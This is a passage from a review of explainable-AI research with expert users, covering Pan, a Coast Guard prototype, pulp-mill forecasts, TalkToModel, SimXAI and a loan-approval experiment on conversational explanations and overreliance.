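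They identified the parts needed for more than 500 questions of this kind and used a mathematical method called formal concept analysis to group questions that need the same parts. Pan matches a typed question to one of these groups and runs the group's search steps.

To find out what Pan should explain, the researchers interviewed four analysts from a different organisation, all with more than ten years' experience. The researchers showed them sample answers, some of which explained the data and some of which also explained the search. All four analysts wanted to verify how the system had searched and to see the data behind an answer. In one of the 114 statements taken from the interviews, an analyst worried that the search criteria might have left something out. The analysts also wanted clear terms and a program that didn't try to sound human.

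Analysts may have to defend their work in court. One said, "an analyst always has to justify what they have done, so does a system".

Pan's developers therefore added a window that shows how Pan has interpreted a question. It lists the cues, goal, expectations, actions and purpose, along with warnings about the limits of the search. Suppose an analyst asks how two suspects are connected, and Pan answers that one phoned the other. Both also know a third man, but he isn't in the answer because this kind of search finds only the shortest connection. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the phone call would not reveal that limit. The analyst can see it in the window, so she knows to ask who else both suspects know.

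She still has to open the window. As Moore and Paris warned, its descriptions can also go out of date if developers write them by hand.

In *The impact of system transparency on analytical reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) later gave ten analysts a realistic investigation to carry out with Pan. Only five could see how the system worked, and the researchers reported that this affected how the analysts reasoned. With groups this small, one unusually good analyst could account for much of the difference. Both groups also used a system that analysts had helped shape, so the experiment tested the explanations but not whether designing them with users helped.

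### Watchstanders who wanted the transcript later

Watchstanders are the staff on duty in a US Coast Guard command centre. They answer distress calls and coordinate rescues. Haque, Lapadula and colleagues (2024) worked with watchstanders in Boston over several visits for *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center*. No rescue call came in while the researchers were there, so they watched the staff respond to a simulated one.

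Everyone at a workshop, including the researchers, wrote down at least ten ideas for using AI or automation in search and rescue. The researchers grouped the ideas, which included software that recommends which boats or aircraft to send, and let the watchstanders vote. The watchstanders' favourite was help with data entry, because they spent a lot of time entering information into several systems. The researchers made data entry the focus of the project.

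The researchers then picked three uses of AI and asked watchstanders to draw each as a storyboard, once with the AI doing the job well and once with it doing the job badly. In the storyboards and interviews, watchstanders worried about callers' privacy, the time needed to correct the AI's mistakes, and liability if it failed. They also questioned whether AI was safe enough for life-or-death situations.

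The resulting prototype listens to a radio call, suggests questions to ask and offers possible answers, which the watchstander can accept or correct. It shows which part of the call or which database each answer came from, and underlines words it may have misheard. In the example, it has turned "no oars" into "no, ours". It can also draft an account of the call and highlight the passages it relied on.

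Watchstanders liked being able to check a suggestion against the transcript. But they asked the researchers to remove the transcript while a call was in progress, because it could distract or bias them. If the researchers had asked only whether watchstanders wanted to see the transcript, they would probably have heard "yes" and missed the timing problem.

The prototypes were clickable mock-ups, and Haque and colleagues left testing whether the explanations were effective to later work. They don't report how many watchstanders took part. The project is therefore good evidence of what these staff preferred, but it can't show whether they would notice "no, ours" during a real emergency.

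### Operators who wanted to ask "what if?"

Pulp mills cook wood chips with chemicals to remove lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together. Operators in the control room try to keep the amount of lignin left in the pulp, called the kappa value, at the right level. Their adjustments usually take hours to have an effect, so it helps to forecast the kappa value. In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) designed a way for operators to question and correct such a forecast. An earlier interface that explained its predictions and asked for feedback had been unsuccessful.

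The researchers first interviewed five operators, who wanted short, direct exchanges and evidence that the system used their feedback. One suggested that the system should reply with a question or propose something else to do, as colleagues do when they discuss a problem.

Six operators then worked in pairs with the designers, changing printed sketches of possible features and throwing out those they didn't want. They rejected competitive scoring because they were all working towards the same goal. They also doubted that people would keep rating the AI's forecasts, since only the AI would benefit. One said, "you would get tired of it after a while".

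The better idea of making the forecast itself interactive came up during the first of these sessions. Operators can drag a planned adjustment or a change in conditions, such as wetter wood chips, into the graph and see a new forecast. This is a what-if explanation, like the one that showed the loan applicant what her score would have been without the missed payment. The operators' changes also show the developers what the operators think the model has overlooked.

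Three operators new to the project each tried a mock-up for about 45 minutes. All were generally positive about the graph, and one said that "today we guess a lot". The researchers asked for the operators' impressions but did not measure whether the graph helped anyone control the process or predict the model's output.

A what-if forecast shows how the model's prediction changes when an input changes, which may differ from how the pulp would respond. For example, operators may have added extra alkali, which helps remove lignin, mainly when the wood was difficult to cook. The records would then often show high kappa values alongside extra alkali. A model trained on them might predict that adding alkali raises the kappa value, when in fact alkali lowers it. An experienced operator would spot that mistake but might accept a subtler one. The forecast in the final design also covers only 90 minutes,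 so it may end before the adjustment has had much effect.

On the other hand, operators eventually find out what happened. One liked the interactive graph partly because "afterward, you can see if you were correct or not". An operator who makes this comparison every day may learn when to distrust the forecast, a chance the refused loan applicant doesn't get. But she can check only the adjustments she makes, not the alternatives she tried on the graph and rejected.

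Twelve operators took part in the project. The designers drew the sketches before the workshops, and Hashmati and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the operators' choices. They recommend starting with a session where operators come up with their own ideas.

### Software that scientists couldn't open

These three projects assumed that people could use the system once it existed. Simkute (2024) questions that assumption in the doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*. For the thesis, Simkute spent four days at the Rosalind Franklin Institute, a life-science research centre in Britain. Its scientists were collecting more data than they could process by hand, but few used the AI software the institute's own developers had written for them.

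Simkute observed and interviewed five scientists, and also interviewed four developers and the head of the AI team. When Simkute asked the scientists to demonstrate the software they needed for their work, three couldn't open it. All five struggled with the command line, where users type instructions instead of clicking buttons. One had hundreds of datasets waiting and expected analysing them by hand to take a lifetime.

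The developers hadn't realised how much of a problem this was. For at least one program, they installed everything before the training workshop, so the scientists never practised installing it themselves. Afterwards the AI team handed out a questionnaire. The team's head admitted that people would say the course was fine and the team would congratulate itself without checking what anyone had learned.

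The head of the team also saw the difficulty as a safeguard, because people who didn't understand the software wouldn't use it and so couldn't be misled by bad results. But the scientists were all skilled in statistics, and the obstacle was often just installing or starting the program, which has little to do with judging an analysis.

The software had a slider that highlighted only results with a confidence of, say, 90%. It might have helped the scientists judge the output, but they didn't know such a feature existed. During the interview, the head of the team looked for it in the training booklet and found it wasn't there. Another developer tried to show Simkute a confidence display but couldn't get it to work.

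The users could have asked the developers, some of whom worked in the same building, but they usually tried colleagues or the internet first. One user mentioned pride and "not wanting to admit that you do not understand something". A developer took the lack of complaints as a sign that people were managing. Like PEA, the developers relied on users to say "Huh?" when they were confused, but the users were too embarrassed to do so.

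Two of the five scientists worked closely with the developers because their projects required it. One recalled that at first "we could not communicate with each other at all". After about three months of regular meetings, they understood each other much better, and the scientist felt free to say when an explanation made no sense. One developer had refused to write a graphical interface, but began to reconsider when scientists said they wouldn't use the program without one. Another had spent months working alone on a program, and then found that the scientists now wanted something different.

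Simkute therefore recommends that developers and users agree on a schedule of meetings and start meeting before the software is finished. Simkute also recommends that developers help users through the first weeks and split training into two sessions. Users would try a realistic task alone between the sessions, so that the second could address any problems they had.

This advice is sensible, but nobody has tested it at the institute. The two scientists who worked with developers were more patient with faulty software and more willing to help improve it, but one of them already had some programming experience. Their interviews don't show whether they had become better at recognising a wrong result.

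### When there is no time to ask

The scientists had months to ask questions, but a watchstander on a distress call may have two minutes, and she has to act before she is satisfied with the software's answers. If asking a question and reading the reply takes 20 seconds, three questions use up half the call, and she may miss what the caller is saying.

Simkute's framework for designing explanations is based on research into how experts make decisions. It uses three factors, which are expertise, risk and time pressure. Expertise means experience in the job, not knowledge of AI. Risk is how serious a mistake would be, and time pressure is how serious a delay would be. Each factor can be high or low, which gives eight combinations.

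An expert with plenty of time and a risky decision should be able to explore the data freely and change inputs to see what happens. If time is short, the system should show one item at a time, mark what is critical and hide the details until she asks. A novice needs more guidance, such as a list of factors in order of importance. Simkute cites research finding that people under time pressure decide better with less information, but tend to use every source they are given. Software that answers unlimited questions could therefore make a rushed decision worse.

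Designers need to classify situations as well as people, because the same person can move between these combinations within minutes. A watchstander is under great time pressure during a call and much less when she writes it up, which would explain why she wants the transcript only afterwards. An analyst can study Pan's warnings when preparing evidence for court, but may skip them while searching for a kidnapped man.

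The framework is less convincing for decisions that are both risky and urgent. It recommends slowing down experts who make risky decisions, for example by making them acknowledge an explanation, and it makes no exception for urgent cases. This might prevent a hasty mistake, but the delay could be fatal on a distress call. Simkute illustrated the framework with imaginary newsroom scenarios and discussed it with designers, but did not test whether it leads to better decisions.

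When users can't ask questions during a case, they have to do some of their learning before and after it. In training, watchstanders can learn which kinds of words the software mishears, and in rehearsals they can practise noticing those errors while a caller is talking. The Coast Guard already runs simulated cases, which could include realistic failures from the storyboards of AI doing badly. After a real case, staff can review a recording, ask what they had no time to ask, and tell the developers what to change, much as Duke's monthly committee did with Sepsis Watch. Simkute cites a study of cardiac surgery departments in which departments were more likely to introduce a new technology successfully if they practised with it and then discussed how it had gone.

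Trainers can also plant errors in a rehearsal to see who catches them. But training teaches people about errors in general, and the watchstander still has to recognise one when it happens. She needs a quick cue, such as the underlining, that she can take in without asking a question. Developers must repeat the training when they change the software, or staff will look for the old version's mistakes.

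Developers can't always be involved in this. In *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues argue that being able to question an AI system can save lives in high-stakes work, if developers plan for it from the start. They add that where security is critical, developers may not be allowed to know how people will use the system. In that case, the users' own organisation would have to design the rehearsals and run the reviews.

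### Whether users ask for what helps them

People may ask for explanations that they like but that don't improve their decisions. Simkute's review gives some reason to worry about this. In a study by Bussone and colleagues, healthcare professionals ignored explanations that lacked medical detail. A design team that consulted them would probably have added more detail, but detailed explanations made them trust the system more and rely on it too much. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people working with an AI more willing to accept its recommendations, right or wrong, but not more accurate.

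Users may also fail to ask for things that would help. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people were less likely to follow wrong advice when the design pushed them to think about the explanation than when it only showed it to them, but few busy professionals would ask for a design that takes more effort.

In the projects described here, however, users mostly didn't ask for reassurance. Analysts wanted to know what a search might have missed, operators rejected scoring systems that the designers had expected to motivate them, and watchstanders asked for less information during a call. Developers would have been unlikely to guess all of this without consulting users.

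Still, being able to check an answer is useful only if people do check. One watchstander said the label "suggested" gave them confidence that they could verify the options. That confidence might lead some people to check and others to assume they don't need to.

The best response to the objection is to let users say what they need and then test whether providing it helps. None of the four projects compared a system that users had helped to design with one that developers had designed alone. The Coast Guard could make this comparison using simulated calls that contain known transcription errors. Some watchstanders would get no explanations, some would get explanations designed by developers alone, and the rest would get explanations designed with watchstanders. Researchers could count the errors each group caught and measure how long it took to respond to the caller.

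*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the British defence laboratory that helped to develop Pan, explains why such experiments are rare. Few military staff are free to take part, so there may be too little data for a statistically significant result. Researchers also seldom know what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. Simulated calls avoid this problem because the researchers know what the caller really said. To collect more data from few participants, they could have each watchstander handle many calls with all three versions, in varying order so that practice doesn't favour one of them.

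## TalkToModel: turning users' questions into computations on a model

TalkToModel answers questions about a machine-learning model, similar to the way Pan answers analysts' typed questions by searching a police database. A user types a question such as "how important is BMI for the predictions?", and the program works out which calculation would answer it, runs that calculation on the model and reports the result. It works with classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) whose data fits in a table, for example with a row for each patient and columns for features such as age and blood glucose.

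### What people want to ask

Researchers at IBM had already collected questions that such a program should answer. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) surveyed XAI methods and listed the questions each could answer. They then asked 20 designers and user researchers at the company what users of their AI products wanted to know.

The resulting XAI question bank has nine main categories. Four concern the system in general: its training data, output, performance and how it works overall. In the other five, users ask why the system made a particular prediction, why it didn't make a different one, what it would predict if the input changed, what change would produce a different outcome, and how much the input could change without affecting the outcome. As an example of the last kind, an approved loan applicant with a clean record and an income of $6,000 a month might ask how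 much income she could lose and still get the loan. The answer is $1,000 a month.

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 included questions about whether the system would change over time, why it used a certain feature, what a technical term meant and what had happened to other users.

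The designers often ranked "why" questions as the most important, especially after a surprising result. They recalled only three questions about changing the input or the outcome, though the pulp-mill operators wanted such explanations. Few commercial products offered them at the time, and people may not ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the bank into a co-design method in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. A team first collects users' questions, then picks explanation methods that can answer them.

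The bank relies on designers' memories of what users asked. For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud while they searched museum collections with an AI program. The researchers found 11 questions that the bank lacked, such as which museum a picture came from, whether the program learned from the user's searches and how updates had affected it. The art historians often wanted to know who had made the program.

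Lakkaraju and colleagues asked 26 doctors and policy researchers how a dialogue with a model should work. Many imagined questioning it as they would "another colleague" who has to justify a diagnosis. Twenty-three wanted the program to keep the context of earlier questions, and 17 thought it should choose the explanation method. The latter is understandable, since only 11 of the 26 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

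Three of the researchers behind these interviews later built TalkToModel with a fourth colleague. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

### From a typed question to an answer

TalkToModel has a small formal language with 24 operations. For example, "filter" selects cases, "change" alters a feature, "predict" runs the model and "topk" lists the most important features. The question "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes:

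filter age greater than 35 and topk 3

A language model called T5 translates users' questions into the formal language. The developers trained it by writing 687 templates with blanks, such as "Explain the predictions on data with ___ greater than ___", each paired with its formal version. Software fills the blanks with features and values from the dataset, which usually gives 20,000 to 40,000 training examples. A hospital could therefore set up TalkToModel for its own data without writing new examples. As T5 writes an expression, the program blocks anything that would break the rules of the formal language, so the result can always run.

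In one printed conversation about diabetes, the user asks what the model predicts for patients older than 30 and what it would predict if their BMI were 10 points higher. TalkToModel selects those patients, runs the model, adds 10 to each BMI and runs it again. It then inserts the results into a prewritten template. The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients as they are and for 69.9% with the higher BMI. The answer repeats the age limit and the change to BMI, so the user can check which calculation the program ran.

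The user then learns that BMI ranks about third among the eight features for this group, and asks which two features are more important "for these people". TalkToModel interprets such phrases by looking back through the conversation for the last filter, here "age greater than 30". The system replies that the top two features are glucose and the "pedigree function", a measure of family history. This answer is right partly by luck, because the reply lists the two most important features regardless of where BMI ranks. If BMI had ranked second, it would have been on the list.

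Methods for measuring feature importance can disagree. TalkToModel therefore tries five versions, four settings of LIME and one of a similar method called SHAP, and gives each a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = F(1) + F(2) + ... + F(K)

To calculate F(k), the program takes the explanation's k highest-ranked features, adds small random amounts to them many times and averages how much the model's predicted probability changes. K is half the number of features, so it is 2 for a model with four features. Suppose one explanation of such a model ranks glucose first and BMI second. Disturbing glucose changes the probability by 0.10 on average, and disturbing both changes it by 0.14. These add up to a score of 0.24. Another explanation ranks age first and glucose second, with changes of 0.03 and 0.11, and scores 0.14. TalkToModel uses the first explanation because disturbing its top-ranked features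 changes the model's predictions more.

The score depends only on which features rank highest, not on whether they raise or lower the prediction. An explanation that wrongly shows high glucose lowering the risk of diabetes would score as well as one with the correct direction. This is a serious gap, because 21 of the 26 professionals whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed said they looked at the direction for certain features.

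In tests on three datasets, the explanations TalkToModel selected scored better than those from each single method in almost every comparison. But the tests measured how predictions change when the features are altered, and TalkToModel selects explanations in much the same way, so the tests favour it.

### How often TalkToModel understood the question

To test the translation, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, which covered diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. Online workers reworded them, which left more than 500 usable questions. The largest version of T5 produced exactly the right expression for 76.8% of the diabetes questions, 66.4% of the reoffending questions and 63.5% of the credit questions. When a question needed a combination of operations that had not appeared in training, accuracy fell to 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6% respectively.

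The paper calls this a high degree of accuracy, but the program got a quarter to a third of the questions wrong, or slightly more. T5 is tiny by today's standards, so its errors are weak evidence of what current models could do. But they do show a risk in the design. Because the program allows only expressions that can run, a mistranslated question still gets a fluent and correct answer, but to a different question. Users can notice this if they read the part of the answer that repeats what the program calculated. MYCIN gave doctors a similar chance to notice a misunderstanding by displaying its interpretation of WHY.

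### What people preferred and what they got right

In the user study, 45 health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered questions about a diabetes model. The health workers included doctors, pharmacists and medical scribes, and almost none had experience with machine learning. Everyone answered five questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a point-and-click dashboard that could do much the same analyses. They could mark a question "could not determine".

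| | Health workers | Machine-learning practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Found TalkToModel easier | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| Felt more confident with TalkToModel | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| Would be more likely to use TalkToModel | 73.3% | 53.8% |
| Questions answered with TalkToModel | 86.2% | 93.9% |
| Questions answered with the dashboard | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Correct when answered with TalkToModel | 91.8% | 100% |
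| Correct when answered with the dashboard | 66.1% | 62.5% |

If we count unanswered questions as wrong, the health workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The practitioners got about 94% and 46%, respectively. Although the practitioners got more answers right with TalkToModel, only about half of them expected to prefer it in future. One said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself" than get an answer within seconds.

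The questions mostly tested whether people could find information. A typical one was whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about patient 49. Someone could ask TalkToModel and copy the answer without knowing what "mattered more" meant. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several clicks to answer, about the most important features for one patient. TalkToModel also cut the median time per question from 159 seconds to 76. These advantages would help a busy nurse, but they don't show that she would understand the model better afterwards.

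*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) reports a much smaller comparison, in which five people with healthcare backgrounds used a conversational explainer and a dashboard to examine a heart-disease model. Their accuracy and ratings were not clearly higher for either tool, and all three participants who gave interviews recommended combining the two.

### SimXAI: one language model and 11 functions

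TalkToModel's templates are reliable, but their wording is stiff. A language model can reword the finished answer to make it more natural, as in *XAgent*, where Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert instructed the model not to add or omit information. For questions about terminology, however, they let it answer from its own knowledge because they preferred an inaccurate answer to none.

*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formal language, the specially trained translator and the templates with a single language model that can call functions, small programs that each do one job. The language model receives the user's question, the conversation so far and a description of 11 functions based on the question bank. One function returns a prediction from the model being explained. Six explain how that model works overall, why it made a prediction, why it didn't make another, what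 would change the outcome, what would leave it unchanged, and what would happen if the input were different. The last four describe the model, its data, its performance and the meaning of its output.

The language model decides whether it needs a function and which one. It takes the details the function needs from the question or earlier in the conversation, and asks the user for anything missing. After the function runs, the language model puts the result into words.

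This helps with follow-up questions. In one example, a user asks TalkToModel, "What if the glucose was 50?" and is told the patient is unlikely to have diabetes. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel keeps glucose at 50, sets BMI to 105 and predicts diabetes. SimXAI correctly sets glucose to 105 and predicts no diabetes. TalkToModel's reply states both values, so an attentive user could catch the mistake, but a hurried one might conclude that a glucose level of 105 is dangerous.

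In tests, SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of single questions and 88% of questions in short conversations. In longer conversations, it chose correctly 92.5% of the time for a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and 96% for one that predicts heart rate. These figures aren't comparable with TalkToModel's, which required the whole expression to be right. SimXAI was scored only on its choice of function, so the mix-up between glucose and BMI could have counted as correct. There were only eight longer conversations, written by another language model, GPT-5.1. Five members of the research group gave them an average of 3.75 out of 5 for realism.

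The test with people is more convincing. Thirty people without special expertise used the original TalkToModel and a version in which SimXAI handled the conversation, with the same diabetes data, classifier and explanation methods. Excluding questions they marked as unable to answer, people answered 92.1% correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original. They also took less time with SimXAI (5.8 minutes instead of 7.4), and 24 of the 30 preferred it.

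TalkToModel's 59.0% is far below the 91.8% that health workers achieved with it in the earlier study. Both the participants and the questions were different. Some of the new questions required a follow-up such as "How about this patient's BMI?", which is the kind of question TalkToModel handles worst. The new study therefore shows that SimXAI handles follow-ups much better, but it probably exaggerates the difference for someone who asks complete questions.

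### After the assistant is gone

In both studies, people could use the explainer while they answered. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) took it away before the test. They trained a model on too little data, so that it made systematic mistakes, such as predicting that people would rent more bicycles in strong winds. Forty-two people whose jobs involved making decisions practised with the model and with graphs of how each feature affected its predictions. Some could also question a language model that had access to the bicycle model, while others had a fixed page of questions and answers.

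Afterwards, participants had to predict rentals, answer questions about the model and identify where it went wrong, all without an assistant. On average they got about 48% of the questions about the model right and 33% of those about its errors, well above the 20% and 17% expected from guessing. But participants who could hold a conversation earlier did no better than the others on any of the three measures.

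The study is preliminary, and participants used both kinds of help only modestly, so it can't rule out a benefit for people who ask more. It also compared conversation with written guidance, not with a dashboard alone. Still, it suggests that users who answer correctly with the tool open may not have gained lasting understanding. Enjoying a conversation also doesn't protect users from relying on bad predictions, a danger that *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) examined in a loan-approval experiment.

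Like most earlier dialogue systems, TalkToModel and SimXAI leave users to decide when they have asked enough. *Mediators* (Feldhus et al., 2022) makes this explicit with an explanation dialogue that repeats until the user is satisfied.

### Where an explanation can become unfaithful

Even if the program interprets the question correctly, its answer can misrepresent the model because of an error in either the explanation method or the language model that writes up the result. Suppose a diabetes model relies mainly on glucose. The explanation method may correctly rank glucose first, but the language model then writes that BMI matters most. Or the method may wrongly rank BMI first, and the language model reports that ranking accurately. In both cases, the user reads that BMI matters most.

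Nguyen and colleagues evaluated only the wording of SimXAI's answers, by checking whether it was faithful to the output of the functions. They found that 93.6% of answers were faithful in conversations about text and 91.5% in those about heart rate. Conversations in the user study averaged ten turns. If 8% of answers misreported the output and these errors were independent, more than half of all ten-turn conversations would contain at least one.

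TalkToModel largely avoids wording errors by using templates. To reduce errors in the explanation method, it picks the most faithful of five candidates, but that one can still be wrong. SimXAI has no check of its own on the method, and Nguyen and colleagues say that an answer can match a function's output even when that output is misleading. Their user study could not reveal this, because it counted a participant's answer as correct if it agreed with the information the system provided. Someone who accurately repeated a wrong ranking would have been marked correct.

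Developers can deal with wording errors by displaying the function's output beside the sentence, much as the Coast Guard prototype linked its suggestions to the transcript. That won't help if the output itself is wrong, and asking again may not help either, because the method may give the same wrong ranking every time.

What-if questions let users partly check an explanation, because the answers come from running the model itself rather than an approximation of it. A user who is told that BMI matters most to the prediction for a patient can ask what the model would predict with a lower BMI, and then with lower glucose. If only the change in glucose affects the prediction, she has reason to doubt that BMI matters most. But she has to think of the test herself, and the language model has to report the results correctly.

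### Questions with no function to answer them

According to Slack and colleagues, TalkToModel's formal language can express 30 of the 31 main questions in the question bank. But they had first left out what they call socio-technical questions, about the people and organisations around a model. SimXAI's 11 functions leave similar gaps. Neither system has an operation designed to answer questions about:

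- how other people have used the system and what happened to them
- whether the system has changed since an update, or learns from the user's own questions
- who built it and who is responsible for its mistakes
- why the developers chose a certain feature or dataset
- how a nurse or loan officer should use the output in the rest of her work
- what would happen in the world, as opposed to in the model, if something changed.

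Users can easily miss the last of these gaps because the answer sounds right. One of the test questions for TalkToModel is what patient 34 needs to do to be diagnosed as unlikely to have diabetes. The program looks for changes to the patient's record that would alter the prediction. As with the pulp-mill forecasts, those changes might not alter the real outcome.

The systems also have no operation for checking what a user concludes from a true answer. Another program, Explanation Navigator, is meant to do that.

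Developers could fill some of the gaps by adding details to the model's description, including whom to contact. The Model Facts label at Duke already named the developers. Other answers depend on the user's workplace, so someone there would have to supply them.

The program needs to recognise questions it can't answer. MYCIN also had fixed question types, but users of TalkToModel and SimXAI can type anything and may assume the software can handle it. TalkToModel has to turn every question into a valid expression, so it may calculate something irrelevant. SimXAI can reply without calling a function, using the language model's general knowledge. If a nurse asks who is responsible for a wrong prediction, it could give her a sensible paragraph about responsibility in hospitals that has nothing to do with her own hospital. It would be more useful to add a twelfth function that passes such questions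 to a named person.

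## A loan-approval experiment: what users gained and lost by asking questions

People who questioned TalkToModel got more correct answers about a model than people who used a dashboard. But a loan officer also has to decide when to follow a model's advice and when to overrule it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) tested whether conversation helps with that decision. They expected people who used a conversational interface to understand the AI better, trust it more and judge better when to rely on it than people who used a dashboard. They registered these hypotheses before collecting data, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

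The 306 participants, recruited online, acted as loan officers. Each judged ten applications, described by 11 features such as income, loan amount and credit history. They first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. Each time, they also named the three features that had influenced them most. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was right about seven and wrong about three. In a pilot, 20 people had judged about 60% of them correctly without help, so the AI's advice was more accurate than most people's own judgement.

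Everyone received the same advice, but the explanations differed:

- 61 people saw no explanation.
- 61 had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation: the most important features, the smallest change that would reverse the advice, what-if predictions, the steps of a decision tree, and the general effect of any one feature.
- 62 got the same five explanations from a scripted chat, by clicking on questions based on the XAI question bank.
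- 61 used a scripted chat that also compared the explanations with the features they had said mattered to them.
- 61 could type anything to a chatbot that used GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It ran the same explanation methods and put the results into its own words.

The researchers added the GPT-4 chat as a follow-up, so it wasn't part of the registered plan.

### Measuring when people rightly disagree

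Accuracy doesn't measure whether people know when to overrule the AI. Suppose the AI is right about applications 1 to 7 and wrong about 8 to 10. An officer working alone gets four of the first seven right and two of the last three. On the remaining one of those three, she makes the same mistake as the AI. She is therefore right about six of the ten and disagrees with the AI about five.

She then sees the advice. Of the three applications where she was wrong and the AI was right, she changes her mind about two. Of the two where she was right and the AI was wrong, she changes her mind about one. The study's main measures of reliance come out as follows:

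agreement = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions = 8/10 = 0.80

switching = changes to match the advice / initial disagreements = 3/5 = 0.60

correct AI reliance = own mistakes corrected / own mistakes where the AI was right = 2/3 = 0.67

correct self-reliance = own correct judgements kept / own correct judgements where the AI was wrong = 1/2 = 0.50

The paper calls the last two measures relative positive AI reliance and relative positive self-reliance. Overreliance lowers the second of them.

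The officer makes seven correct decisions. A colleague who accepts all ten pieces of advice also gets seven right, with a correct AI reliance of 1 and a correct self-reliance of 0. Unlike the colleague, the officer catches one of the AI's errors, but she also rejects one piece of good advice.

### More agreement, but no better decisions

The table gives the average for each group.

| | Agreement | Correct AI reliance | Correct self-reliance | Accuracy | Minutes spent |
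|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 52 |
| Scripted chat with comparison | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 62 |

People agreed with the AI more often when they had explanations of any form, and they also gave up more of their own correct judgements. People without explanations kept 57% of their correct judgements, compared with 29% for those using the dashboard and 11% for those using the GPT-4 chat. The differences between these three groups were all statistically significant.

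Explanations also seemed to help people correct their own mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only the plain scripted chat did better than no explanation, and the overall difference between the groups (p = 0.026) would have missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers set because they were testing four hypotheses. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Explanations seem to have mostly moved people towards the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

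In this experiment, that did little harm to people's scores. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have got 70% right, better than the average of any group, so a participant who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have been sensible to follow all of it. But a bank that wants its officers to catch the AI's errors gains nothing from an officer who accepts all its advice. The explanations were supposed to help people tell good advice from bad.

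The self-reliance figures are also rough, because each person's figure depends on at most three applications, and on fewer if she made some of the AI's mistakes herself. The AI was highly confident about two of its three errors, so people who looked for signs of doubt would have found few. Even so, the drop is large, and it appeared in every group that received explanations.

The researchers had hoped that comparing people's reasons with the AI's would make people reflect, but it made no significant difference to their trust in the AI or reliance on it. In the GPT-4 chat, people sent 1,946 messages, about 40% of them from a list of suggested questions. Some people asked the chatbot whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If it repeated the AI's advice, they may have taken its answer as an independent second opinion, though the researchers didn't examine this.

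### Whether conversation improved understanding

The experiment did not support the hypothesis that conversation gives people a better understanding of the AI than a dashboard. After the ten decisions, participants rated statements about their understanding on a five-point scale, such as whether they could understand why the system gave specific explanations. The researchers found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two scripted chats after adjusting for participants' background in machine learning and their general attitudes to technology and automation. The paper's abstract still says that conversation can give people a better understanding than a dashboard, and its conclusion mentions "slightly better" understanding, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

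They also calculated an objective score for how well participants understood the AI's reasons, based on how well the three features each participant named matched the AI's most important features according to SHAP. The groups with explanations did differ on this score (H = 16.19, p = 0.001), but only because the GPT-4 group scored lower than each of the others. Participants in that group could ask anything they liked and spent the longest on the task.

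The measure is flawed because participants named the features that influenced their own decisions, not those they thought the AI used. An officer who knows that the AI relies on credit history, but disagrees with it and decides by income, would get a low score. Such disagreement probably doesn't explain the GPT-4 group's result, since its members agreed with the AI 89% of the time. More likely, many of them accepted the advice for reasons of their own.

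### The illusion of explanatory depth

The researchers suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, a term the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they demonstrated the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower than they had at the start.

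People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later studies also found the illusion in children and experts.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely causes of the illusion. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They confuse knowing the names of a system's parts with knowing how the parts work together. They can't easily tell what a complete explanation would include, though they can easily tell whether they have named a capital city. And they rarely have to explain complicated things. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know something because they could easily look it up or ask an AI. If so, having a chatbot at hand could strengthen the illusion even when its answers are good.

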